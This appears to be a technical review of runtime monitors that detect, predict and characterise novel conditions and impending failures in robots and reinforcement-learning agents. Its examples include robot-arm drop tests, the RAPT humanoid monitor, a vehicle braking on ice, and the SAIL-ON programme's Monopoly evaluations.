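Setting each threshold at the 99th percentile of ordinary scores and measuring the buffer time before each drop made the differences clearer. With the sphere, the nearest-neighbour detector and the recurrent network had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98, yet their alarms often came after the drop. With the box near the table's edge, the nearest-neighbour detector gave the earliest warnings, because an unusual position is apparent from a single state.

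### Finding the last useful moment

A positive buffer time does not show that anyone could have prevented the drop. To find out, Haider and colleagues replayed each episode that ended in one:

1. They recreated the episode's starting conditions exactly. This was possible because the simulation had no randomness.
2. They let the policy run until one step before the drop, then switched to a fallback policy that simply kept the arm still.
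3. If the box still dropped, they replayed the episode and switched one step earlier, and so on back to the start.
4. The latest switch that prevented the drop became the deadline. An alarm counted as a true positive only if it came before then.

| Change | Successes in 100 episodes | Drops | Preventable drops | PEDM's AUROC | PEDM's true positive rate | PEDM's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
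| Big box | 14 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Heavy box | 82 | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Box position | 89 | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The fallback had to take over an average of 10 to 20 steps before a drop to prevent it, depending on the change. With the moving box, it could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops, however early it started. The fallback keeps the arm still, which does not stop a box that moves by itself, so a different fallback might have prevented more.

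PEDM had the best average true positive rate, 0.65, but its average false positive rate was 0.81. The other two detectors did worse on both measures. PEDM's AUROC of 0.98 for the moving box is almost no guide to its usefulness, since PEDM gave a timely alarm for only 29% of the drops.

However, the true positive rates understate how well the detectors did. The published figures match shares of all drops, including those the fallback could not prevent, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 0.40 with the moving box and 0.84 on average. On this reading, PEDM gave a timely alarm for 122 of the 151 preventable drops, or 81%.

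The false positive rates match the share of changed episodes in which the arm did not drop the box. Most of these alarms probably reflected a real change that did not lead to a drop in that episode, but others may have occurred by chance. If the steps were independent, an alarm threshold at the 99th percentile would produce a false alarm in about 40% of ordinary 50-step episodes. With the heavy box, the nearest-neighbour detector also had a false positive rate of 40%, and it gave a timely alarm for only 10% of the drops.

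### Later tests with robots

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) searched for a similar deadline for a robot arm carrying an object on a flat plate at full speed. The object can slide off when the arm changes direction quickly. To find the last moment when an emergency stop would still save it, they halved the search interval each time instead of going back step by step. They also did this on a physical robot, repeating the same movement with stops at different times.

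In one comparison, the novelty detectors raised an alarm on every run, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would never finish a delivery. In simulation, the detectors caught every failure, but only 37% to 39% of the runs they flagged would have failed. On the physical robot, about half would have. The simulated alarms typically came after 8% to 27% of the movement, so false alarms were a bigger problem than late ones.

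In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied how the deadline for an alarm depends on the response to it. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot every 8 or 10 steps and ran the robot several times from each saved state. The robot either continued with its policy or first performed a scripted manoeuvre, in which it paused, sometimes lowered and released the object, and pulled back. They called a state recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least 50%.

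One policy failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures had any recoverable state if the robot continued, compared with 34 when both responses were available. However, for a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

Under continuation, every real monitor that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested raised its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the cases they could compare. The monitors were not necessarily slow, because the chance to recover often ended early. For the same policy, alarms at random times were also late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

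Their results also show that responding earlier is not always better. In 8 of 20 failures they examined more closely, the scripted manoeuvre's chance of success rose again after falling. Haider and colleagues counted every alarm before the deadline as useful, which assumes that an earlier switch would have worked too. This is plausible for an arm that keeps still, since it cannot drop a box it has not yet lifted, but it may not hold for more complicated responses.

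Some failures happen too fast for a monitor that accumulates evidence to catch. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm stops a robot arm and locks its joints. Without this stop, the arm left its safe region in 83 of 180 faulty runs. In the hardest cases, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

Many evaluations use a looser definition of "early". *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports early alarms for 48% of failing episodes on one set of simulated tasks, but it counts any alarm before the time of the shortest successful run as early. The failure may already be inevitable when such an alarm is raised. Li and colleagues tested early warning more strictly by comparing only runs that were still in progress at a quarter of the maximum length. On the four tasks with enough data, FIPER's balanced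 accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with between 0.66 and 0.85 on complete runs of the same tasks.

### What a false alarm costs

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a robot can tolerate if it stops and restarts after each one. They measured losses in resets, and counted the time for a typical successful attempt as 0.1 resets. One policy failed in about 137 of every 1,000 attempts. Each failed attempt lasted 220 steps, which is equivalent to 0.23 resets. A perfect detector that stopped all 137 immediately would save about 31 resets.

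Each false alarm adds about 1.24 resets, because the robot must reset and try again. About 25 false alarms, or 2.9% of the 863 attempts that would have succeeded, would therefore cancel the entire saving. Across both main policies, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3% for a perfect detector. The limit is lower for real monitors because they miss some failures and detect others late. For this policy, the limit for a monitor that looked for a lack of progress was 1.01%, but its actual false alarm rate was 7.25%.

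These limits apply to failures that waste time, because every failure in the experiment was an attempt that ran out of time. Missing one did little harm. If a failure could injure someone, preventing it might justify many more false alarms. A monitor can also improve performance when it triggers a better response. In *RoboRecover* (2026), a simulated benchmark, adding a monitor improved both interventions tested. Performance reached 77.0% when the robot returned to an earlier state and 75.5% when it applied a short learned correction.

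### Harmless and harmful novelty

A novelty is harmful if it leads the agent to violate a safety requirement, and harmless otherwise. The same change can be either, depending on the situation. Suppose the vehicle starts braking on ice at 10 m/s and needs 50 m to stop. It stops safely if the nearest obstacle is 300 m away, but crashes if the obstacle is 30 m away. The error in predicted deceleration is 3 m/s² in both cases, so a detector that uses only this error gives both the same score.

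In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small policy network on Cartpole, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They measured novelty by the estimated density of each 20-step trajectory under the training data, and safety by the smallest distance from the limits on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Under many settings, the density fell sharply while the safety margin stayed large. The policy coped well on average with changes in mass but tended to do worse as gravity increased.

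A novelty can also be harmful when the agent succeeds at its task. In the robot-arm experiment, the policy delivered the heavy box in 82 episodes and dropped it in 30, so it must have done both in at least 12.

FIPER, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually varied. Requiring both conditions is meant to prevent alarms about harmless novelty. This rule predicted 91% of failures and raised fewer false alarms than a rule that required only one condition. The paper suggests requiring only one where failures could endanger people, because that rule warns earlier and misses fewer failures.

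The two-sign rule would probably not help on ice. The policy receives familiar speeds and positions and confidently chooses to brake, so neither sign appears.

### Predicting the violation directly

Some monitors predict whether the agent is about to violate a safety requirement instead of detecting novelty. Zolfagharian (2024) developed one called SMARLA in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*. It uses the agent's Q-values, which estimate the future reward for each available action.

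To train SMARLA, Zolfagharian ran the agent from random starting points and labelled each episode safe or unsafe. He grouped states with similar Q-values and recorded which groups each episode visited. He then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to estimate the probability of a safety violation from the groups visited so far. In its most cautious setting, SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this probability exceeds 50%.

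He tested this setting on 1,000 new episodes in each of three simulations:

| Simulation | Violation | Violations predicted | Average steps left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Cart leaves its track | 99 of 99 | 105 | 11 |
| Mountain Car | Car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 74 | 2 |
| Highway driving | Collision | 40 of 59 | 3 | 46 |

Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 50% removed all false alarms on Cartpole, but it cut the average warning from 105 steps to 83 and the shortest from 67 to 8. The journal article *SMARLA* (2025) describes the warnings as coming about halfway through an episode. On the highway, that left only about three steps, and one in the worst case. Zolfagharian did not test a fallback, so the results do not show whether any of these warnings would have prevented a violation.

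SMARLA also needs examples of the violations it should predict. For the highway, 222 of its 4,000 training episodes were unsafe, and the training and test episodes came from the same environment. If an episode reaches a group of states that did not occur in training, SMARLA ignores that group. Zolfagharian considered stopping the agent instead, but such groups were rare and the predictions worked without them. If the environment changed, however, these new groups could be the main evidence that something is wrong.

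A predictor trained on dry road could therefore warn too late on ice. Suppose the vehicle again starts braking at 10 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle. A perfect predictor for dry road would predict a safe stop until the remaining distance fell below the distance needed to stop on dry road. This happens 6.7 m from the obstacle, when the vehicle is still moving at 7.3 m/s and would need 26.7 m to stop on ice. A novelty detector could have raised the alarm more than 23 m earlier, but it would have done the same if there had been no obstacle.

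### Monitors that adjust to the change

Lin and colleagues tried to predict violations in changed conditions as well. Their monitor uses the last five states to predict the next five, then calculates the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle beyond the required minimum. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction errors. The monitor adjusts the allowance as it compares earlier predictions with what happened, using the rule

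δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ sets how fast δ_t adjusts, and e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. After an error exceeds the allowance, δ_t falls, which makes the allowance larger and the monitor more conservative.

Tests of the monitor used two simulated cars driven by reinforcement learning policies. One drove through hallways using distance readings from 21 laser beams, and the other raced among other vehicles. When five of the beams were missing, the monitor predicted 56% of violations. After its prediction model was trained further, it predicted 94%, on average 4.75 steps ahead, and 76% of its alarms were correct. With up to five other vehicles on the race track instead of one, the further-trained monitor predicted 98% of violations, but only 59% of its alarms were correct.

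The further training used trajectories from the changed conditions, including crashes, so these results do not measure how well the monitor would work when the conditions first changed. The monitor also predicted no more than five steps ahead, using perfect information about the map, the car's state and the obstacles. At ten steps a second, five steps would give the vehicle on ice about 5 m of warning, but it needs 50 m to stop.

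The monitor's guarantee also concerns long-run averages. With the settings Lin and colleagues used, it ensures that the allowance covers the error on at least 79.5% of steps over a run of 200, but it ensures nothing over 20 steps. An emergency that develops within a few seconds could be over before the guarantee applies.

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, also forecast safety measures over time. They note that developers of such monitors often have limited access to a learned component's internal workings and training data.

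Different monitors can also complement each other. *ReAP* (2026) combines a predictor of where a robot's next action will lead with a detector that looks for visible signs of failure. Each caught failures that the other missed. Raising an alarm when either monitor triggered caught more failures than requiring both to trigger, but it also produced more false alarms.

A novelty detector could work with a violation predictor in a similar way. For instance, when the vehicle first brakes on ice, the detector could warn that the predictor's dry-road model no longer applies. But the predictor would need an estimate of the remaining grip to determine whether the vehicle can still avoid an obstacle 60 m away.

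## How can an agent work out what has changed?

An estimate of the remaining grip is one possible result of novelty characterisation, which means describing what has changed, beyond the bare fact that something has. For the vehicle on ice, a full characterisation would supply five things:

- **Which variables:** the speed falls too slowly under braking, while the other readings look normal.
- **Since when:** at some point after the last normal hard stop, two minutes ago. The cruising in between gives no evidence about grip.
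- **What kind of change:** the road has lost grip, as opposed to a fault in the brakes or the speedometer.
- **How large:** full braking slows the vehicle at 1 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².
- **How dangerous:** from 10 m/s the vehicle needs 50 m to stop, so it cannot stop for an obstacle 30 m ahead.

Danger is the hardest of these to supply, because it depends on the surroundings and the available responses as well as on the change.

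### Linking a description to a response

In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) pair each characterisation with a response. The characterisation describes the novelty in terms of what the agent already knows, or states what the agent is unsure about. For example, if a self-driving car meets an unfamiliar object on the road, it should work out whether the object is moving and, if so, in which direction and how fast. It might then wait for the object to leave the road. If the object resembles a dog, the car can respond as it would to a dog. If the car cannot characterise the object at all, it falls back on a default response assessed as low-risk, such as slowing down or stopping.

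A car has only a few possible responses, so designers can use them to decide which distinctions it needs to make. A dog's breed is irrelevant if the car would brake for any dog. Liu and colleagues also propose one module that ignores irrelevant novelties, such as a strange object in a roadside shop, and another that assesses the risk of each response. The agent acts on its first description of the novelty, observes the result and revises both the description and the plan.

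Liu and colleagues used this framework to build a chatbot that learns new phrasings of commands, but their driving examples are only proposals. There may also be no low-risk default. Stopping is reasonable in a car park but can be dangerous on a motorway, and on ice the car may not be able to stop in time.

### Eight types of novelty

Researchers in the SAIL-ON programme developed a hierarchy of eight types of change. Holder and colleagues illustrate its final version with examples from chess. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives a physical example of each type in a version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds at pigs from a slingshot.

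| Type | What changes | Example in chess | Example in Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | Other actors | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | A fan blows objects sideways |
| Actions | What other agents do | The opponent takes more time per move | An existing air current pushes upwards harder |
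| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece | Round wooden blocks become magnetic |
| Environment | Conditions that belong to no single thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | Gravity pulls upwards |
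| Goals | What other agents try to achieve | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type | The air current pushes objects down instead of up |
| Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay | A storm begins when the first bird dies |

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) gives a formal test for each type. It also separates changes to an environment's rules, such as stronger gravity, from changes to the situations in which its episodes begin, such as blocks that start each episode at twice their usual speed.

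The type of a novelty can depend on how a designer describes the environment. For example, ice on the road is a change of environment if a simulator stores grip as one number for the whole world, but a change of relations if it stores grip for each pair of tyre and road surface. An agent that has learned its own description of the world may classify the ice in yet another way.

The hierarchy also has no obvious place for some faults that matter for safety. The "actions" type covers only the behaviour of other agents, so it excludes a failure of the vehicle's own brakes. A designer could treat the failed brakes as an object with a new attribute, but that label would not distinguish them from a harmless new ornament on the dashboard.

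An agent can identify a novelty's type without knowing its size, when it started or how dangerous it is. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes a version of Monopoly in which a new property colour replaces an old one. An agent that cannot adapt could keep playing without trouble, as long as its software accepted the new colour. A fallen tree on a road and a car in an unusual colour could both count as object novelties. Holder and colleagues report that there is no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a novelty will be, partly because the difficulty depends on the agent. In the programme's last phase, agents were expected to characterise novelties by type, although this ability did not significantly help them adapt.

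### Tracing an alarm to variables and times

The simplest way to find the affected variables is to compute an anomaly score for each one and look for the highest scores. This is less informative when the detector has a memory, because a reading from several seconds ago may have caused the current alarm.

Integrated gradients, a general method for explaining a neural network's output, can assign shares of the score to earlier readings too. It compares the actual readings x with a baseline x′ of ordinary readings. If F is the anomaly score, the share of reading i is

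A_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The method moves gradually from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual readings (α = 1) and adds up how much each reading changes the score along the way. These contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the whole rise in the score.

For example, suppose a car's anomaly score is the squared difference between its two front wheel speeds. The left sensor reads 10 m/s and the right one 14 m/s, so the score is 16. A baseline of 10 m/s for both wheels attributes the whole score to the right sensor, while a baseline of 14 m/s attributes it all to the left. Both calculations are correct, but if the car is travelling at 10 m/s, only the 10 m/s baseline identifies the faulty sensor.

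Even with a good baseline, the shares show which readings raised the score, but the fault may be elsewhere. On ice, nearly all of the score would come from the speedometer, even though it is working correctly.

### RAPT: monitoring and diagnosis on a humanoid robot

Munn and colleagues combined this kind of attribution with a live monitor in RAPT, which they tested on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The policies that control the robot learned in simulation to walk, throw and perform two dances. RAPT works as follows:

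1. **Model ordinary motion.** A neural network with a memory learns from simulated runs of the trained policies. At each step it compresses about 140 readings from the robot's body and tries to reconstruct them, giving a mean and a variance for each. For walking, it learns to predict the next readings instead.
2. **Calibrate on the real robot.** The robot performs the task briefly under ordinary conditions, and RAPT records the highest scores. This prevents constant differences between the simulator and the real robot from triggering alarms.
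3. **Check for anomalies.** RAPT raises an alarm if the score of any single variable exceeds its calibration maximum by five standard deviations, or if the average over all variables exceeds its own maximum by three. A separate check raises an alarm if a raw reading falls well outside its recorded range.
4. **Respond.** The alarm triggers a response that the operator chose beforehand, such as halting in a fixed standing posture.
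5. **Attribute the alarm.** Integrated gradients assigns shares of the score to each variable at each of the last 200 steps, which cover four seconds. A sudden shock tends to concentrate the shares near the alarm, while gradual wear spreads them over the whole period.
6. **Diagnose the cause.** A large language model receives these shares, the movements of the joints and details of the task, such as the commanded walking speed. It then picks the most likely cause from 21 predefined categories.

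The separate alarm for each variable matters because averaging the scores can hide a local fault. If one joint's score rises by 70 and the other 139 scores stay the same, the mean rises by only 0.5. Munn and colleagues compared 48 variants of the model in simulation, all at their 0.5% limit on false alarms. Variants that used the highest single score detected 54% of anomalous episodes on average, compared with 40% for those that used the mean.

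Only steps 3 and 4 run live. The checks take about 1.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between the robot's decisions. Attribution and diagnosis come afterwards, and Munn and colleagues do not use the language model to trigger safety responses. The robot therefore halts or falls in the same way whatever the cause. The alarms for single variables could in principle show immediately which joint is behaving strangely, but an engineer learns the likely cause only after the event.

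The 27 runs on the physical robot included 24 anomalous ones, with disturbances such as pushes, soft ground, added weight, changes of footwear and obstacles. RAPT detected 18 of the 24 (75%) and raised no false alarms in the three ordinary runs, but three runs are far too few to check whether it meets the 0.5% limit outside simulation. The learned model alone detected 16 of the anomalous runs and the simple range check alone detected 15, so most of the detections did not depend on the learned model.

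The diagnosis was correct for 12 of 16 real failures (75%), compared with about 5% expected from guessing among 21 categories. The correct cause was among the top three suggestions for 14 of the failures. When the language model also received one camera image, its first choice was correct for 14, because the image helped to distinguish an obstacle from a motor fault. With only 16 cases, the true accuracy without the image could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The sample included only failures that RAPT had detected and that had complete data, so these results do not cover failures that RAPT missed.

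Munn and colleagues present the diagnosis as an aid to engineers. It helped find discrepancies between the simulator and the robot, such as wrongly set motor controls. But it may not distinguish between closely related physical causes, so it does not replace human judgement.

### Estimating a hidden parameter

Attribution can point to the speed readings, but a vehicle also needs an estimate of how much grip remains. Gamage and colleagues withhold quantities such as mass and friction from the agents in their tests because an agent in the real world cannot observe them directly and has to infer them from how things move.

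Suppose designers have a dynamics model f with an adjustable parameter θ. The agent can look for the value that best explains its recent transitions:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ ‖s_{i+1} − f(s_i, a_i; θ)‖²

For the vehicle, let k be the strength of braking as a fraction of its strength on dry road. If x_i is the loss of speed that the dry-road model predicts between two readings, and y_i is the actual loss, the best estimate is

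k̂ = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i²

With ten readings a second, full braking on dry road should reduce the speed by 0.4 m/s between readings. If the speed actually falls by 0.12, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09 m/s, the average is a quarter of the expected value, so k̂ is 0.25. Full braking now provides a deceleration of only 1 m/s², and the vehicle can recalculate its stopping distance.

The estimate improves with more data. If each measured loss has a random error of 0.05 m/s, a single reading gives k with a typical error of 0.125, half of k's true value. After 25 readings, the error falls to 0.025, but by then the vehicle has been braking for two and a half seconds.

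Using older data as well is risky, because some of it may come from before the change. If half of the readings come from an earlier stop on dry road, k̂ is about 0.625, and the estimated stopping distance from 10 m/s is 20 m instead of 50 m. The agent therefore needs to estimate when the change happened too. For each possible starting point τ, it can assume normal braking before τ, fit k to the readings from τ onwards, and add up the squared errors:

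E(τ) = Σ_{i<τ} (y_i − x_i)² + min over k of Σ_{i≥τ} (y_i − k x_i)²

To estimate when a change began, an agent can split its readings into two groups at each possible starting point and add up the squared differences between each reading and its group's mean. The best starting point gives the lowest total. For successive losses of 0.41, 0.39, 0.12 and 0.08 m/s, placing the change at the third reading gives a total of 0.001, while placing it at the second gives 0.057.

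This method depends on what the agent does. While the vehicle cruises, every x_i is zero, so the formula for k̂ divides zero by zero. It also depends on the model. If friction is the only adjustable parameter, the agent will attribute any weak braking to low friction, even if the brakes have failed.

A broader approach lets the agent revise several parts of its model. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, a planning agent with an explicitly written model of its world. When its predictions fail, HYDRA looks for changes to the model that would make them match what it observes. This requires a model in which each part has a clear meaning, unlike a neural dynamics model, which may have thousands of weights but none that represents a specific property such as friction.

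### Comparing rules before and after a change

When a world has discrete rules, as a board game does, an agent can write them down and look for differences. Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) used two graphs to do this for Monopoly in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Baltic Avenue – has price – $80". Some facts, such as who owns a property, change during normal play, while others, such as its price, should stay fixed. A rule graph stores which fact changes when the player takes a given action while certain facts hold. For example, rolling a five from Baltic Avenue moves the player to Vermont Avenue.

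After learning the normal game, the agent checks the fixed facts and the rules at every step. Any new, missing or altered link counts as a novelty, and the altered link also describes the change. If Baltic Avenue now costs $400, the agent can identify the affected property, the attribute, and the old and new values. Detecting changes to random elements takes more evidence. A fair die also rolls sixes, so the agent can detect a die that favours them only by monitoring how often each number comes up.

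When the rule graph predicts the next state badly, the agent searches for a better graph by trying small modifications. Each one adds a newly observed fact as a condition of an existing rule, removes conditions from a rule, or adds a new rule. The agent explores the most promising graphs first and stops when one predicts the observed state closely enough.

For the vehicle, the failed rule might be "full braking reduces the speed by 4 m/s each second". If the state includes a new fact, such as "the road surface is ice", the search could make this a condition for weaker braking. Without such a fact, the agent can record only that braking has become weaker.

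An independent team created altered versions of Monopoly to test Peng and colleagues' agent, without telling them what had changed. The agent detected 73.8% of the novelties, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms. The team kept the missed novelties secret so that nobody could tailor the method to them. The agent's win rate did not always fall in those games, so some of the changes may not have mattered.

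These figures measure detection, and there is less evidence about characterisation. Peng and colleagues tested the rule search on 200 turns of a Monopoly game. Its predictions quickly became much better than random but never perfect. The test did not measure how accurately the search describes a rule that has changed. The method also starts from a state already divided into named facts, which a robot with a camera would first have to extract from its images.

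Several rules can explain the same observation. If a player pays double rent once, the rent may have doubled for that property, every property of that colour, or the whole board. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) aim to characterise changes quickly from limited observations. According to Holder and colleagues, Loyall and Pfeffer's system looks for minimal changes to its existing model. This is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but it can select the wrong one.

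### Sorting novel observations into categories

An agent that meets several unfamiliar things also needs to recognise which of them belong together, so that it can apply what it learns about one to the others. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) tests this on images from a modified Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and builds a pogo stick. Some episodes include new types of object or added features such as fences.

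The best method they tested first trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for altered copies of the same image and for images with the same known label, and less similar for other images. K-means clustering then divides the images into groups by assigning each image to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its images, and repeating. Images with known labels always stay in the group for their label.

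The network learned from five labelled categories, and the images to be sorted came from those five and five new ones. The method placed 72.3% of these images correctly overall, with 83.9% correct for familiar categories and only 41.9% for new ones. The overall figure mostly reflects the familiar categories because they contained about 870 of the roughly 1,200 images.

Many new objects ended up in the group for the standard environment because most of each image shows the usual trees and ground. In some of Feeney and colleagues' images, the new object covered as little as 1% of the pixels. The unequal group sizes also caused errors, because k-means can sometimes reduce the total distance within groups more by splitting a large familiar group than by separating a small new one.

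The task was easier than it would be in operation, because the method knew in advance how many new categories there were and could examine all of the images together, including the new ones, during training. An agent in operation receives images one at a time. But it could also move and look at the object from another side, which this test did not allow. Feeney and colleagues suggest this as a next step, since an object may look novel only from some viewpoints.

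An agent also cannot tell how an object behaves from its category. Most of the new objects in this dataset neither helped nor hindered the agent, so even a perfect grouping of their images would not show whether an object is dangerous. Grouping camera images also cannot separate a working brake from a failed one if the two look identical.

### Three causes of the same braking shortfall

Suppose full braking slows the vehicle at 1 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². Ice could explain this, but so could brakes that have lost three quarters of their force, or a load that has made the vehicle four times as heavy, as when a 10-tonne truck carries 30 tonnes. All three would produce the same speeds under full braking, so more readings of the same kind would measure the shortfall more precisely but wouldn't show its cause.

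By Bayes' rule, the probability of each cause after an observation is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of the observation given that cause. All three causes would produce 1 m/s², so observing this value multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If a freezing night made ice nine times as likely as a brake failure before the observation, ice is still nine times as likely afterwards.

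To tell the causes apart, the agent needs an action whose result would depend on which cause is present. Suppose the vehicle can also brake gently, at one eighth of full force, and accelerate gently. On a dry road with a normal load, each of these actions changes its speed by 0.5 m/s every second.

| Condition | Full braking | Gentle braking | Gentle acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
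| Ice | 1 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| Brakes at a quarter of their force | 1 m/s² | 0.125 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| Four times the mass | 1 m/s² | 0.125 m/s² | 0.125 m/s² |

Gentle braking works normally on ice but is weaker with damaged brakes or a heavy load, so it distinguishes ice from the other two. Gentle acceleration then distinguishes damaged brakes from a heavy load, because the extra mass reduces acceleration while damaged brakes do not affect it.

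These tests take time because the differences are small. If each measured deceleration has a typical error of 0.2 m/s², a single reading of 0.5 m/s² under gentle braking favours ice over damaged brakes by only about 6 to 1. Averaging 16 independent readings reduces the error to 0.05 m/s², which is enough to tell the two apart. But at ten readings a second this takes 1.6 seconds, during which a vehicle at 10 m/s covers about 16 m. Choosing a safe moment for such a test is a separate problem.

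The best response depends on what has changed. On ice, the vehicle should brake early and avoid sharp steering, since the road limits its acceleration in every direction. Once it reaches dry road, it can drive normally again.

If the brakes have failed on a dry road, the tyres still have full grip. The vehicle can move 3 m sideways in about 1.2 seconds, half the time it needs on ice, so steering around the obstacle may be the best option. It can also slow down with the engine or the parking brake. It should then stay off the road until somebody repairs it, because brake failure, unlike ice, will not clear when the weather improves. A heavily loaded vehicle has sound brakes and good grip but needs a much longer distance to stop. It may be able to continue at a lower speed, but a sharp swerve could shift the load or tip it over.

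A wrong diagnosis can therefore be worse than none. A vehicle that mistakes ice for a brake failure might swerve sharply and skid. If the brakes are damaged but the vehicle attributes the problem to ice, it might slow down for a few kilometres and then return to full speed.

The true cause may also be missing from the agent's list. If the accelerator sticks as the vehicle begins to brake, and pushes it forward at 3 m/s², full braking again slows it at 1 m/s². An agent that considers only ice, brakes and load has to choose one of them, as RAPT's language model has to choose among its 21 categories. Gentle braking would expose the mistake, because the vehicle would speed up at 2.5 m/s², which none of the three causes would produce. This would show that the list is incomplete, and the agent would then need the kind of low-risk default that Liu and colleagues propose.

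## Does knowing what changed help an agent adapt?

In the braking example, knowing the cause helps immediately, because the best response to ice differs from the best response to failed brakes. The largest organised test of this idea gave it little support. It came from SAIL-ON, the programme that produced the hierarchy of eight novelty types. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran SAIL-ON from 2019 to 2023. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the programme's manager, Ted Senator, expected an AI system to detect novelty, characterise it, adapt to it, and then update its model of the world.

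### How SAIL-ON tested its agents

Researchers often test an agent on novelties they invented themselves, so its design may already allow for them. To prevent this, SAIL-ON separated the ten teams that designed agents from the six that evaluated them, as Holder and colleagues describe. The evaluators created the novelties and kept them secret from the designers. The tasks included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, Cartpole, and image and activity recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and in a separate military one.

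According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, the evaluators did periodically release small sets of novelties they had already used, to help the teams improve. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that peer reviewers find it hard to verify results when the novelties stay hidden.

A Monopoly trial consists of 100 games. The first games follow the normal rules. At some point, the evaluators change something, such as the rent for a hotel, and keep the change until the trial ends. The agent is not told and has to signal once it is confident that something has changed. For comparison, a baseline agent that plays well but cannot handle novelty goes through the same kind of trial. The evaluators run many trials and vary when the change happens.

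### Measuring detection and recovery

Suppose an agent plays four trials. It signals a novelty two games after the change in the first trial and six games after it in the second. In the third it signals before anything has changed, and in the fourth it never signals. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent signals after the change and not before, so the detection rate is 50%. The false positive rate is 25%, because one trial in four contains a false alarm. The average delay, which covers only the two correctly detected trials, is four games. An agent that notices only the most obvious changes can therefore still have a short average delay.

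For recovery, SAIL-ON used two ratios. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) divides the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

NRP = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)

PTI = P(agent, after) / (P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after))

| Games | Agent wins | Baseline wins | NRP | PTI |
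|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 70% | 60% | – | – |
| First tenth after the change | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All games after the change | 45% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Last tenth after the change | 60% | 30% | – | 0.67 |

Here the agent falls to the baseline's level at first and later wins twice as often. A PTI of 0.5 means the two agents do equally well.

Neither ratio includes the agent's own performance before the change, so a strong agent can score well on both without adapting. An agent whose win rate falls from 80% to 60% after the change has an NRP of 1, even though it may have learned nothing.

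### Recovery without detection

Holder and colleagues draw two lessons that are hard to reconcile with Senator's order of work. An agent's recovery did not depend directly on whether it detected the novelty accurately, and the methods the teams developed for characterising novelty did not significantly improve the agents' ability to adapt. The article gives no figures for either lesson, so readers cannot tell how large a benefit might have gone unnoticed.

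One of the programme's earlier evaluations does supply some figures. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe a Monopoly agent that looks one move ahead. It estimates what its properties are worth, how much rent it will collect and pay, and how close it is to owning a whole colour group. An independent team tested it on nine groups of hidden novelties. These four rows show how loosely detection and winning were connected:

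| Novelty | Trials correctly detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents (medium) | 90% | 94% |
| Changed positions and colour groups (hard) | 32% | 82% |
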